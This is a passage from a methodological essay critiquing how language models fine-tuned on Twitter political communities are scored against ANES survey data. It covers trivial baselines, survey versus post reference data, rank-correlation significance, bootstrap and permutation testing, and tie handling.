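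1 − (6 × 4,942)/(30 × 899) = −0.10.

Trump is last among Democrats and first among Republicans. Trump, the Republican Party and Mike Pence together account for 42% of the total. Disagreements that large would make the correlation far more negative if they weren't offset, mostly by the targets that both parties like. All four racial and ethnic groups and Anthony Fauci are in the top seven for Democrats and the top nine for Republicans.

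If half of the scored communities were conservative, a model would need to know both lists. But eight of the ten communities in the target ranking score are between 77% and 93% liberal. Giving every community the Democrats' order works extremely well for these eight:

| Liberal share of the community | Correlation with the Democrats' order |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 |
| 77% | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.20 |
| 5% | −0.08 |

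A single fixed list, used for every community, would have averaged about 0.80 across all ten, five times the best model's score.

This baseline is trivial only in how it treats the communities, since it takes the Democrats' order from the survey. Some cruder rules need only the 30 two-way labels. They put the 21 targets Democrats favour in one tier and the nine Republicans favour in another, and treat targets within a tier as tied.

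| Rule or model | Target ranking score |
|---|---|
| Democrats' order for the eight liberal communities, Republicans' for the other two | 0.98 |
| Democrats' order for all ten | 0.80 |
| Two tiers, reversed for the two conservative communities | 0.58 |
| Two tiers, the same for all ten | 0.37 |
| Best fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.16 |

A model that put Republican favourites such as Pence and big business at the bottom for everyone would score more than twice as high as the best model in the study. Models trained on millions of political tweets are unlikely to have learned less than this about liberals. A large target bias would explain the result more easily, because it could scramble the order within each community without changing the comparisons between communities. He and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of the task, which may also contribute, but we cannot tell from the scores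 whether the model lacked knowledge or the test failed to measure what it had learned.

Some averages in the survey are also too close for their order to be a useful test. Democrats' averages for Hispanic people, White people and the Democratic Party are 71.27, 71.25 and 71.24, so a different sample of volunteers could easily put them in another order. These near-ties have little effect on the correlation, however, because swapping two neighbours moves each by only one place.

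### The typical profile

Psychologists made the same two comparisons when they studied how well people judge one another. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* distinguishes *trait accuracy*, telling whether one person is more agreeable than another, from *profile accuracy*, telling whether one person is more agreeable than extraverted. Community ranking is a form of trait accuracy, and target ranking is a form of profile accuracy.

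Most people's personalities resemble the average, so a judge who knows only the average profile will agree fairly well with the facts about almost anyone. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* warns that this can inflate profile accuracy, and separates *normative* accuracy, which comes from knowing the typical person, from *distinctive* accuracy, which comes from knowing the particular person being judged. The Democrats' list is the typical profile of the ten largest communities, and it scores 0.80.

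Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found this weakness in tests of language models that simulate individual people. Their baseline predicted each person's answer to a question as the average of the other participants' answers. It was more accurate than the language model in all four of their datasets, including a political one in which GPT-3 scored 75.3 out of 100 and the baseline 76.6. In a dataset with 133 questions, the model's average answers correlated with people's at 0.77. But after Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question, the model's predictions accounted for only 4.4% of the remaining variation.

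People do have consistent views of their own. When participants in another dataset answered the same questions twice, about 61% of the variation around the average answers was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to the question, so a person who was unusually favourable on one question was not necessarily so on the next. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part.

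The usual remedy is to remove the typical profile before scoring. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* does this by standardising each trait across people, so that a profile shows only where someone is above or below average. For target ranking, a researcher would subtract each target's average across the communities, doing this separately for the reference scores and the model's scores. This also removes the target bias, which is the same in every community.

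With the present reference data, though, little would remain to test. If r̄ is the average liberal share, subtracting the average reference score for a target leaves

(rᵢ − r̄)(libⱼ − conⱼ).

Every community with an above-average liberal share then ranks the targets in the same order, by how much more liberals favour them than conservatives do, so the ranking doesn't distinguish one mostly liberal community from another. Communities with a below-average liberal share rank the targets in the reverse order.

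### Ranking the gaps between two communities

The same algebra suggests a third test, which ranks the 30 targets by the Democratic model's score minus the Republican model's score. The subtraction cancels the target bias and reduces the community biases to the same constant for every target, so neither affects the order. Unlike the two-group test, this ranking depends on the relative size of the gaps. In the survey, it runs from Barack Obama, whom Democrats rate 51 degrees higher than Republicans do, to Trump, whom they rate 60 degrees lower.

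A rule that uses only the labels, ranking the 21 Democratic favourites above the nine Republican ones and treating the items within each group as tied, gets a Spearman correlation of 0.79. A model would have to score higher than that to show any knowledge beyond the labels.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, scored a ranking of this kind on groups whose answers they had measured directly. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles and earlier answers of 1,271 people who took a survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county in 2025. The model answered 22 new questions as each of those people, and the researchers registered its predictions before the 2026 survey began, so the human answers could not have been in its training data.

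The model ranked the questions by their average answer with a Spearman correlation of 0.71. This is the closest equivalent to target ranking, with all residents as the one community, although the questions asked about many different things and not about warmth. Two statistical baselines built from the 2025 answers scored only 0.22 and 0.19, so here, at least, no simple rule explained the result. For the gaps between groups, the correlations varied widely:

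| Gap | Correlation between predicted and real gaps |
|---|---|
| City and county residents | 0.88 |
| Black and White residents | 0.68 |
| Full-time employed and unemployed residents | 0.57 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.08 |

The failure on ideology is limited evidence against using models to simulate political communities, because most of the questions were about matters such as local businesses, travel and open windows. Conservatives and liberals differed by only 0.15 standard deviations on average. When Bafna and colleagues split the real respondents into two random halves and ranked the gaps in each, the two rankings correlated at only 0.35, so there was little consistent order to predict. Ranking gaps removes shared errors, but it works only if the groups really differ and the survey is large enough to show by how much.

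### Communities with the same liberal share

For the communities that He and colleagues studied, target ranking is more informative about what liberals and conservatives like, because it uses the ratings directly, while community ranking better tests whether the models order the communities correctly from conservative to liberal. Target biases cannot distort community ranking. Both are weak evidence of what a particular community feels, because the formula computes all 600 reference scores (20 communities by 30 targets) from only 80 numbers, which are the 20 liberal shares and two average ratings for each target.

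Communities 14 and 18 are 49% and 48% liberal, so the formula places their attitudes toward Trump only 0.6 degrees apart, at 48.3 and 48.9, and their attitudes toward every other target even closer. But members of community 14 often share WarRoom.org, the site of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, while members of community 18 often share *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that favours free trade and more immigration. The two communities would probably disagree about illegal immigrants, and perhaps about Trump. A model that captured this disagreement would not score higher on either ranking for doing so, and could score lower.

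The reference data may even favour models that exaggerate how much politics determines opinion. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports an extreme case in which political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. In the mixture formula, political leaning explains every difference between communities, so a model that reduced each community to its politics would match the formula better than the real communities might.

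Using measured attitudes would change both tests. Each target could have its own order of communities instead of one order or its reverse, so the right labels and a list of liberal shares would no longer guarantee a perfect score. Communities with the same politics could rank the targets differently, and the Democrats' order would probably fit them less well. It is unclear how far these baselines would fall. They might hardly fall for Trump and Biden, because party loyalty strongly shapes Americans' views of politicians. They would probably fall further for big business, labor unions and capitalists, on which people who vote the same way often disagree. The Baltimore results are consistent with this. The questions that separated the city from the county barely separated liberals from conservatives, so a reference based on each place's liberal share would have missed most of the difference.

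Surveying a few hundred members of communities 14 and 18 about Trump and illegal immigrants would be a good start to finding out whether this matters, and it wouldn't require surveying all 20 communities. If the two communities' averages are within a few degrees of each other, the formula is a reasonable shortcut, but if they are 20 degrees apart, models currently score better for missing the difference.

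## Whether to compare the model with survey answers or with posts

He et al. had no survey of their 20 communities, so they estimated each community's attitudes from its liberal share. A researcher could instead take the reference data from the communities' 41 million tweets. A high score against survey answers means that the model matches a population's opinions, while a high score against posts means that it matches what a community writes. Opinions and posts can differ a lot because many people never post and those who do choose their subjects.

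### Andrew Yang's popularity on Twitter

Andrew Yang is the clearest example. Jiang and colleagues ranked 16 public figures by the average sentiment of real tweets that mentioned them, and the ANES ratings give a second ranking of the same people:

| Source of the ranking | Yang's place among Democrats | Yang's place among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 1st | 3rd |
| Survey | 11th | 8th |

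The fine-tuned models also ranked Yang high, which matched the tweets but misrepresented the voters. Democrats in the survey preferred all six of his rivals for the nomination to him. Republicans did prefer Yang to the other six, so their tweets may exaggerate a real preference, but they still gave him a cold average rating of 29 degrees.

If a model put the other 15 people in exactly the Democrats' survey order but moved Yang from 11th to first, its Spearman correlation with the survey would be 0.84 instead of 1. Putting Yang first would be correct if the model were compared with the tweets. The two-group test doesn't detect this discrepancy, since Democrats are the warmer party toward Yang in both sources.

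Jiang and colleagues think the likely cause is that Twitter users are not typical of the public. The way a keyword search selects tweets may matter as much. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) describes a method of polling people through their posts on X (formerly Twitter). The method searches for all the candidates in a single query, because a separate search for each one would find too many of that candidate's supporters and overstate support for smaller parties. Keyword retrieval does search separately for each target. A fine-tuned model has much the same problem, because it learns to continue "Andrew Yang is the" from posts by people who chose to write about Yang.

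Some invented figures show how this can change a ranking. Count each person who likes a candidate as 1, each who dislikes the candidate as -1 and everyone else as 0:

| Candidate | Like | Dislike | Neutral | Average for everyone | Average without neutral people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little known | 30% | 5% | 65% | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Famous | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The famous candidate is more popular overall, but if neutral people don't post, the little-known one comes out ahead.

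For other targets, opponents may post the most. Republican tweets mention Barack Obama more than twice as often as Democratic tweets do (33,105 times against 15,390), and use the word "socialist" about four times as often. A researcher therefore can't correct the scores by lowering them all by the same amount.

### Prolific users and silent ones

In the data that He and colleagues used, 89,000 liberals wrote 19 million tweets, an average of about 210 each, and 45,000 conservatives wrote 22 million, about 490 each. Liberals therefore make up 66% of the users but wrote only 46% of the tweets.

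If liberal and conservative users rated Joe Biden as the average Democrat and Republican did in the survey, a population that is 66% liberal would rate him at 52 degrees, and one that is 46% liberal would rate him at 44. Whether these users as a whole feel warm or cold toward Biden therefore depends on whether the researcher counts people or tweets.

This is easy to fix for people who post. The researcher can average each user's posts about a target first and then average over users, so that each user counts once. This doesn't help with people who don't post. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) collected 15,160 valid Twitter accounts from survey respondents, and only 52% of the accounts had sent at least one tweet.

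### Posts compared with their authors' own answers

He and colleagues defended the use of sentiment by showing that a completion's tone nearly always matches its stance toward the target. A post can still give a wrong impression of what its author thinks. Joseph and colleagues checked this directly, using survey answers and tweets from the same people. They read 1,372 tweets about Donald Trump, masks, lockdowns and vaccines by 1,129 people, judged whether each person was for, against or neutral, and compared their judgements with the survey answers.

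Tweets about lockdowns were the hardest to interpret. About 6% of them mentioned homeschooling, and most of those came from exhausted parents, many of whom supported lockdowns as a health measure. A sentiment classifier would label "another day of teaching fractions at the kitchen table, I can't take it" as negative. Enough tweets like that would make a community of parents appear to oppose lockdowns when it actually supports them.

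In the survey, 44% of respondents were neutral on vaccines and 37% on lockdowns, but the annotators hardly ever identified an author as neutral with any confidence. The same pattern could make a little-known candidate rank above a famous one.

Excluding neutral answers, about 30% of the people whose tweets looked pro-mask or pro-vaccine had given the opposite answer in the survey, and about 25% of those whose tweets looked anti-Trump had supported Trump. These shares would be smaller among ordinary users, because the researchers sampled supporters and opponents in roughly equal numbers. With the survey's mix of 66% for masks and 15% against, the 30% would fall to about 9%.

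Changes of mind explain part of the mismatch. Some people who resisted vaccines in 2020 tweeted months later about getting one. But two surveys of the same person agreed more often than a survey and a tweet did, however long the gap. The errors also leaned consistently toward liberal positions. Joseph and colleagues suggest that Twitter's left-leaning users may affect what people are willing to say there. If so, reference data from posts could make a conservative community look more moderate than its members are.

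### Old tweets and rare targets

Jiang and colleagues and He and colleagues both cut off their tweets at the ANES survey, but the tweets and the survey answers still cover different periods. Jiang and colleagues collected tweets going back to January 2019, while the survey ran for nine days in April 2020. Yang had dropped out of the race that February, so many of the tweets about Yang were probably written while he was still running. Tweets about Anthony Fauci must come mostly from the last few weeks before the survey, since few people outside medicine had heard of him before the pandemic.

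In a survey, researchers also ask every respondent about every target, whereas people on Twitter hardly mention some targets. "Trump" appears 188,170 times in the Democratic tweets, while "Hispanic people" appears fewer than 30 times in either party's. If opinions vary by a typical amount, the average sentiment of the 21 Republican tweets that use the phrase has a standard error of about 0.17 on the scale from -1 to 1, which is enough to move a target many places in a ranking. Searching for "Hispanic" instead finds 1,693 Republican tweets, but some of those will be about a business, a neighbourhood or one person's background.

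### Copied tweets and held-out posts

Posts are an especially poor reference when the model has already seen them. Jiang and colleagues found that 64.93% of the Republican model's completions from their best prompt, and 69.56% of the Democratic model's, appeared in the training tweets. Some overlap is unavoidable, because many people will have written a sentence as short as "Joe Biden is a joke". But the models were also trained on the same tweets ten times, which encourages memorisation. To reduce repetition, Jiang and colleagues recommend fewer passes and a less predictable way of choosing words.

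Copying the training tweets doesn't undermine a comparison with the survey, because the tweets didn't contain the survey answers. But if the tweets were also the reference data, a high score could just mean the model had memorized them. Keyword retrieval would then score perfectly, because the tweets it returned would be the reference data.

Using the same sentiment classifier on the posts and the model's completions adds a second kind of circularity. A bias against the word "illegal", for example, would affect both sets of scores and make them agree even if the underlying attitudes differed. Comparing the classifier's scores with human judgements of stance for a sample of the reference posts would reveal this bias.

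The usual remedy for the first problem is to hold out some users. For each community, the researcher could train the model on posts by 80% of the members and use posts by the other 20% as the reference. In *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate*, Nettasinghe, Rao and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier of Twitter users' politics this way, training it on 80% of about 94,000 users and reaching an F1 of 0.98 on the rest. The researcher has to split the data by user, because one person's tweets tend to repeat the same views in similar words. In their study, He and colleagues held out 2% of their data, but only to decide which version of each model to keep.

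Retweets and quote tweets make up most of the data from He and colleagues, so the same message could easily end up in both the training data and the reference. Deleting messages that appear in both from the reference would remove the community's most popular opinions. It is better to delete them from the training data, although this makes the test harder.

Another option is to hold out a period, for instance by training on tweets up to the end of January 2020 and using those from February to early April as the reference. This tests the stronger claim that the model can anticipate what a community will write, but the model would fail on Fauci for reasons that have little to do with the method. A researcher could also combine the two splits by testing on new users in a later period.

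In either design, the model should beat a baseline that retrieves the training users' tweets about a target by keyword and averages their sentiment. If this baseline predicts the held-out users' tweets just as well, there is little reason to train a model. A model is most likely to do better on rare targets, where retrieval finds almost no tweets to average, but the held-out users' tweets are then too few to be a strong reference. The smallest of the 20 communities wrote about 100,000 tweets, so a fifth of its members would supply about 20,000. If they mentioned labor unions as often as Democrats do in the data from Jiang and colleagues, their 20,000 tweets would include less than one about unions.

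### How well posts have matched surveys

The evidence that posts match survey answers is mixed, and the good results come mostly from prominent subjects that divide the parties. In *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates*, Bovet, Morone and Makse (2018) measured support for Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on Twitter during the 2016 campaign and found that its trend closely matched the *New York Times* average of national polls. Clinton and Trump were perhaps the two most discussed people in the country, so the result is little evidence that posts would match surveys on subjects such as Hispanic people or labor unions.

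Nettasinghe and colleagues compared tweets about masks with survey answers across American states. They trained a classifier to recognise the stance of each tweet, then calculated the share of users in each state who favoured masks. The survey was a *New York Times* survey from 1 to 14 July 2020 on how often people wore masks, and the tweets came from the same two weeks. The Pearson correlation across states was 0.63, which when squared means the tweets account for about 39% of the variation between states in the survey. This is respectable for such different measures, but two states with similar survey results could easily differ widely on Twitter.

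The same study also shows that estimates from posts can rank states well by political leaning even when the overall level is wrong. Its classifier labelled about 6.6 million users as liberal and 2.1 million as conservative, so only 24% were conservative in a year when Trump won 47% of the vote. Yet the conservative share of users in each state had a correlation of 0.86 with the Republican share of the state's vote.

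Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, found a much larger mismatch between posts and survey answers across countries. They trained classifiers to detect ten basic values, such as tradition, security and hedonism, in Reddit posts. Across the forums of the 50 American states, how often tradition came up had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 with conservatism in a survey, and 0.63 with religiosity. Across 32 countries, the ten values had an average correlation of -0.03 with questionnaires that measured the same values directly.

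The second comparison is more relevant because both sides measured the same thing. In the comparison of states, a high score meant people discussed tradition, whether or not they approved of it. Users of both the religion and atheism forums in the study, for example, discuss tradition a lot and are negative about it. Part of the failure across countries could be measurement error, since the researchers translated the posts into English by machine and their classifier's rankings agreed only moderately with human ones. Still, an average so close to zero gives no sign that the posts could replace the questionnaires. Borenstein and colleagues advise against using online behaviour as a direct proxy without further qualitative work.

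### Turning posts into a poll

Researchers can also try to correct for the ways in which people who post differ from the public. In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, Cerina and Duch (2026) did this for the 2020 presidential election. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles and recent tweets of users who had mentioned Biden or Trump, and had it estimate each user's age, sex, income, education, past vote and current choice. A statistical model then estimated how each type of person would vote and weighted the types by their numbers in each state. The resulting state estimates were about as accurate as those of FiveThirtyEight, a polling aggregator.

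In this method the language model labels real people rather than inventing respondents. Cerina and Duch justify this in their 2023 preprint on the grounds that an election poll has to pick up daily changes in opinion, and new posts contain information that the model's training data could not. They also put the cost of labelling a user at less than one cent, compared with more than $70 for each respondent to the main 2020 ANES survey.

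Human workers labelled many of the same users, which gives some idea of how much a post reveals. When the humans and the model both assigned a user to one of the two major parties, they disagreed only 3% of the time. But the model agreed about just 71 of the 354 people whom the humans expected not to vote. As in the study by Joseph and colleagues, committed people are much easier to classify from their posts than uncommitted ones. The model was also strongly biased towards high incomes. In a sample of 1,000 people, it would put about 590 more above $100,000 a year than a human would.

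The accurate results depend on the whole procedure, not the posts alone. Cerina and Duch warn that simply adding up social media samples typically gives severely biased estimates. Their statistical model also uses each state's results in 2012 and 2016, which already predict most of the outcome.

For the 2024 election, Cerina used an updated version with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023 and so didn't include the results. The final poll used 1,054 users and correctly predicted 50 of the 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.). Assuming that each would vote as it had in 2020 would have given 45 correct predictions. The other six all moved from Biden to Trump, so much of the poll's advantage may come from measuring one national shift correctly. That shift is still useful information about voters, and the posts must have supplied some of it.

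A similar correction could improve the reference data for community models. To compare a model of Republican tweets with Republican voters, a researcher could weight the held-out users by age, education and past vote before averaging their attitudes. It would also help to sample people through subjects other than politics, as Cerina does by also searching for trending topics. The correction makes less sense for a community that exists only online, such as readers of *Reason* who gather on Twitter, because no census describes its members. A researcher interested in what they write should leave their posts unweighted, or at most count each person once.

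### Scoring a model against both

Comparing a model with both held-out posts and survey answers can help locate an error. If the model disagrees with its community's posts, the error is probably in the training or in how the researcher measured the model's output. If it agrees with the posts but not with the survey, as it does on Yang, reproducing the posts more faithfully would not help it match the survey.

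A model can also be closer to the voters than the tweets are. Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuned models usually chose the right party for illegal immigrants and big business, where keyword retrieval chose the wrong one. If labels from the tweets were the answer key, the models would typically get 27 of the 30 targets right instead of 29, and two of the three answers marked wrong would match the voters'.

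## How large a rank correlation must be to mean something

A ranking test produces a single correlation, such as the 0.16 that the best models reached in target ranking. Two unrelated rankings rarely have a correlation of exactly zero, so a researcher first needs to know how far from zero it could be by chance.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation*, the coefficient for two unrelated orders of n items has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/(n − 1), so its standard deviation is 1/√(n − 1). With more than ten items, it roughly follows a normal distribution, and about 95% of pairs of unrelated orders have a coefficient within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. With fewer items, one can calculate the exact probabilities by counting the possible orders.

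| Items | Standard deviation | Chance of a perfect order | Smallest score significant at the 5% level (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 1 in 6 | none |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1 in 120 | 1.00 |
| 20 (communities) | 0.23 | negligible | 0.45 |
| 30 (targets) | 0.19 | negligible | 0.36 |

A rank correlation across three groups can never be statistically significant, so it meant very little that three language models all put Democrats, independents and Republicans in the right order.

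For a single community, a target ranking score of 0.16 is less than one standard deviation above zero. About one in five random orders would score at least that high.

### Ten communities are not ten tests

The published 0.161 is an average over ten communities, and averaging reduces noise. If the ten scores were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.186/√10 = 0.059, and 0.161 would be 2.7 standard deviations above zero, which would be good evidence of a real correlation.

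Eight of the ten communities have almost the same reference order, and all ten models began as copies of the same GPT-2. If the model for one liberal community happens to rank labor unions correctly, the models for the others probably will too.

The size of this effect can be worked out. Suppose a researcher shuffles the names of the 30 targets in the reference data, in the same way for every community. For any two communities, the correlation between their chance scores is then

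(correlation between the two models' orders) × (correlation between the two reference orders).

The table treats the eight liberal reference orders as identical and the other two as unrelated to them and to each other.

| Correlation between the models' orders | Standard deviation of the average | 0.161 in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.059 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
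| 1 | 0.15 | 1.1 |

He and colleagues don't report how similar their models' orders are, but any correlation above about 0.17 between them makes the result non-significant. Models with the same starting point, tuned on mostly liberal tweets, very likely produce orders more alike than that, so target ranking doesn't clearly beat chance. Untuned GPT-2's lowest score, -0.253, isn't clearly different from chance either. GPT-2 described the targets in much the same way for every community, so the last row of the table applies, and the score is only about 1.7 standard deviations below zero. GPT-2's original attitudes may therefore not be opposed to the survey's.

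The community ranking result is easier to distinguish from chance. With random rankings, the average correlation would have a standard deviation of at most 0.23, even if all 30 targets gave the same information. The score with message passing, 0.498, is 2.2 times that. But beating chance is a weak test here, because the rule that more liberal communities like everything more already scores 0.40.

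### The ten communities left out

He and colleagues scored target ranking only on the ten largest communities. All the models had negative correlations on the other ten, each with fewer than half a million tweets, which the researchers cited as evidence that these communities had too little text.

Requiring a minimum amount of text is sensible if the researcher sets the minimum in advance. But when a group is left out partly because it scored badly, the average of the remaining groups is too high. At the extreme, a researcher with only random scores for 30 targets could discard every negative score and report an average of about 0.15. He et al. dropped a block of communities by size rather than choosing them individually, so their average is less inflated than that. But if the ten omitted communities averaged below zero, the average over all 20 must be below 0.08, half the published figure.

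The omission also removed seven of the eight politically mixed communities, which were the main reason for going beyond two parties. Their scores may have been negative because fine-tuning on little text left those models closer to untuned GPT-2, which also scored below zero. Reporting both averages would have let readers see how much the result depends on the omission.

### What the plus-or-minus figures cover

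The paper reports its best target ranking score, in percent, as 16.1 ± 0.4. The ± comes from generating the completions five times with different random seeds, while keeping the same fine-tuned models, 30 targets and ten communities. It therefore shows how much the score would change if the researchers generated the text again, but not how much it would change with other targets. Even changing the wording of the prompt has a far larger effect, moving the score for the same models between 7.1 and 16.1.

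*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, October 2026) separates variation between runs from variation due to the choice of questions. The researchers gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. Each model answered four times in English, Spanish and French. Mistral Large came out 1.31 points further left on the economic axis in French than in English. This shift was stable across the four runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.32, but it depended on which questions were included. When the researchers redrew the questions at random, the 95% interval ran from -3.19 to 0.94.

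### Redrawing the targets

The confidence interval comes from a technique called the *bootstrap*. For community ranking, a researcher draws 30 targets at random from the list of 30, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher calculates the average correlation for that sample and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The confidence interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

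Two models with the same average can have very different intervals. Take an average of 0.47 over 30 targets:

| How the average arises | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 22 targets at 1 and 8 at -1 | 0.15 to 0.78 |
| Every target near 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.54 |

The ± figures don't reveal which interval is closer to the truth for He and colleagues' scores.

What to redraw depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, studied programs that grade automatic summaries. Their data have the same shape as a table of communities and targets, with summarization systems as rows and input documents as columns. They calculated 95% intervals from half of the systems and documents, then checked how often the interval contained the correlation in the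 other half. For an average of correlations, the kind of score that community ranking uses, the results on three datasets were:

| What they redrew | Intervals that contained the new result |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 62–73% |
| Systems only | 72–73% |
| Both | 88–93% |

An interval computed by resampling only the targets is fine for a claim about these 20 communities. It would be too narrow for a claim about Twitter communities in general, which requires resampling the communities as well.

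The bootstrap also assumes that the items are independent. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that several recordings of one speaker are correlated, and that ignoring this makes intervals too narrow. Seven of the 30 targets were rivals for the same Democratic nomination, so they are a bit like seven recordings of one speaker. A careful researcher would resample each such group as a unit. In an extreme example of dependence from MathWorld, two unrelated quantities each wander at random over time. Their Spearman correlation doesn't settle at zero however long the series gets, and has a variance of about 0.22. A model's monthly scores could therefore correlate strongly with monthly polls even if the two were unrelated.

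A further objection is that ANES chose the 30 targets rather than drawing them at random. Levy Yeyati and colleagues face the same problem with the Political Compass, so they read their intervals only as a measure of how much a result depends on particular questions. It is reasonable to read a bootstrap over targets the same way.

### Shuffling the names

A *permutation test* measures what chance would produce. For target ranking, the researcher shuffles the target names in the reference data, recalculates the average correlation over the ten communities, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose average is at least 0.161. Each shuffle must be the same for every community, because separate shuffles would treat the communities as independent and reproduce the misleadingly small 0.059.

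In community ranking, a researcher can shuffle either the community names or the target names. Shuffling the communities tests whether the model's scores are related to how liberal a community is, but a model that is simply more negative for conservative communities could pass. Shuffling only the targets tests whether the model has learned that communities should rank in opposite orders for Trump and Biden. This test is more useful because a model with no knowledge of the targets would do no better with the correct names than with shuffled ones.

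A similar test can compare two models. For each target, the researcher tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the two models' scores. If the swapped data often show a difference as large as the real one, chance could easily explain the real difference. Message passing raised the best community ranking score by 0.045, and random connections beat real ones by 0.014 with the same prompt. Neither difference should count for much until someone runs this test.

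Showing that two correlations differ takes more data than most people expect. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data*, asked eight language models about 32 US Supreme Court cases, such as whether states may ban religious gatherings in a pandemic. They correlated each model's answers with a survey of Americans, with the justices' votes, and with the leanings of documents in large training collections. Llama-3-70B's answers correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a collection similar to its training data, and at 0.48 with the Democrats surveyed. Both correlations were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not.

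T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the general public, but this does not establish that it is closest to the public. Its correlation with the public was significantly higher only than its correlation with the Court. Despite large differences in the coefficients, Xu and colleagues could not show that T0 was closer to the public than to Democrats or to any of the training collections. GPT-4o and two versions of the OLMo model, however, were significantly closer to several training collections than to the human groups.

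The Williams test was used to check whether a model's answers correlate more strongly with one reference than with another. It allows for both correlations involving the same model's answers. With 32 cases, and two references that correlate with each other at 0.3, the difference between the two correlations must be about 0.37 to be significant under the standard formula. If the references correlate at 0.8, a difference of about 0.19 is enough.

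Even a significant difference may hold only under the conditions of the test. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues ordered five models from left to right, four of the ten pairs reversed between English and Spanish on each axis. Between English and French, four pairs reversed on the economic axis and five on the social axis. Some reversals mean little because the models were almost level. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, were only 0.064 points apart on the English social axis. But on the economic axis in Spanish, all four reversals came from Mistral Large, which moved from furthest right to furthest left. Its shift of 1.72 points held up when the researchers resampled the questions. With a different Spanish translation, the shift shrank to 1.19 points and no longer held up. A ranking of models by how well they represent a community could be just as sensitive to the prompt's language or wording,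 and collecting more completions with the same wording would not reveal this.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Researchers who test automatic graders of machine translation have argued about averaging for years. They have a table with translation systems as rows and source sentences as columns, and they compare a program's grades with human ones. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, describe three ways to do it, and each has a counterpart for communities and targets:

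| Grouping | Calculation | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| By item | Correlate the systems' grades for each sentence, then average over sentences | Community ranking |
| By system | Correlate the sentences' grades for each system, then average over systems | Target ranking |
| None | Correlate all the grades at once | All 600 combinations of community and target in one ranking |

Without grouping, the model also has to correctly compare different communities' attitudes toward different targets, such as whether Republicans like big business more than Democrats like Biden. In these comparisons, neither community bias nor target bias cancels out.

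The three can disagree completely. Imagine a model that ignores party and gives Democrats and Republicans the same score for each target, equal to the average of the two real ratings. For Obama, Black people, Biden, big business and Trump, it does as follows:

| Grouping | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| By community (target ranking) | 0.45 |
| None | 0.42 |
| By target (community ranking) | undefined |

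A researcher who pooled everything would report a respectable 0.42 for a model that cannot tell the parties apart.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 12 combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient on the grades from 32 automatic metrics. Changing the grouping altered the ranking of the metrics more than switching between Pearson, Spearman and Kendall did. Pearson correlation on pooled scores, without grouping, gave the most stable rankings when they split the inputs into random halves. That stability helps when choosing among metrics, but it doesn't make the pooled score suitable for communities, where it mixes two questions that should be answered separately.

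Gao and colleagues also include a fourth option, which averages each system's grades and then ranks the systems. This would be nearly useless for communities, because it would rank them by their average warmth toward all 30 targets, and in the reference data that ranking just reproduces the order of their liberal shares.

### Ties and missing correlations

The community ranking score in that example is undefined because the model gives both parties the same number. A correlation divides by the spread of the scores, which is zero when the scores are identical. Researchers usually drop such cases from the average, which can raise the average of a model that fails to distinguish between communities. Suppose a model's correlation is 0.5 on each of 20 targets and 0 on each of ten difficult ones, for an average of 0.33. If it gave every community the same score on the ten difficult targets, those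 targets would be dropped and the average would rise to 0.5.

In a real competition, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag found that leaving undefined correlations out of the average favored MaTESe, a metric that produces many ties. MaTESe had an average correlation of 0.281, ahead of Metric-X at 0.270, but its average covered only 773 sentences, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773, Metric-X scored 0.296. The three also showed that sorting Metric-X's grades into a few coarse bins raised its score, because hard sentences got identical grades and dropped out. A researcher should therefore always report how many groups the average includes. Counting undefined correlations as zero removes the advantage of dropping hard sentences, but it is unfair when the human scores are also tied or nearly tied.

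Averages over hundreds of completions seldom tie exactly, so ties hardly affect He and colleagues' results. They matter more now that models can answer survey questions directly. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag found that when GPT-4 graded translations with plain numbers, between 47% and 70% of the pairs were tied, depending on the languages. For two metrics that calculate a continuous score, at most 1.3% were tied.

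Ties can also be correct. If people feel the same about four little-known politicians, a good model should give all four the same score. Their example with six items shows how badly the usual measures handle this:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
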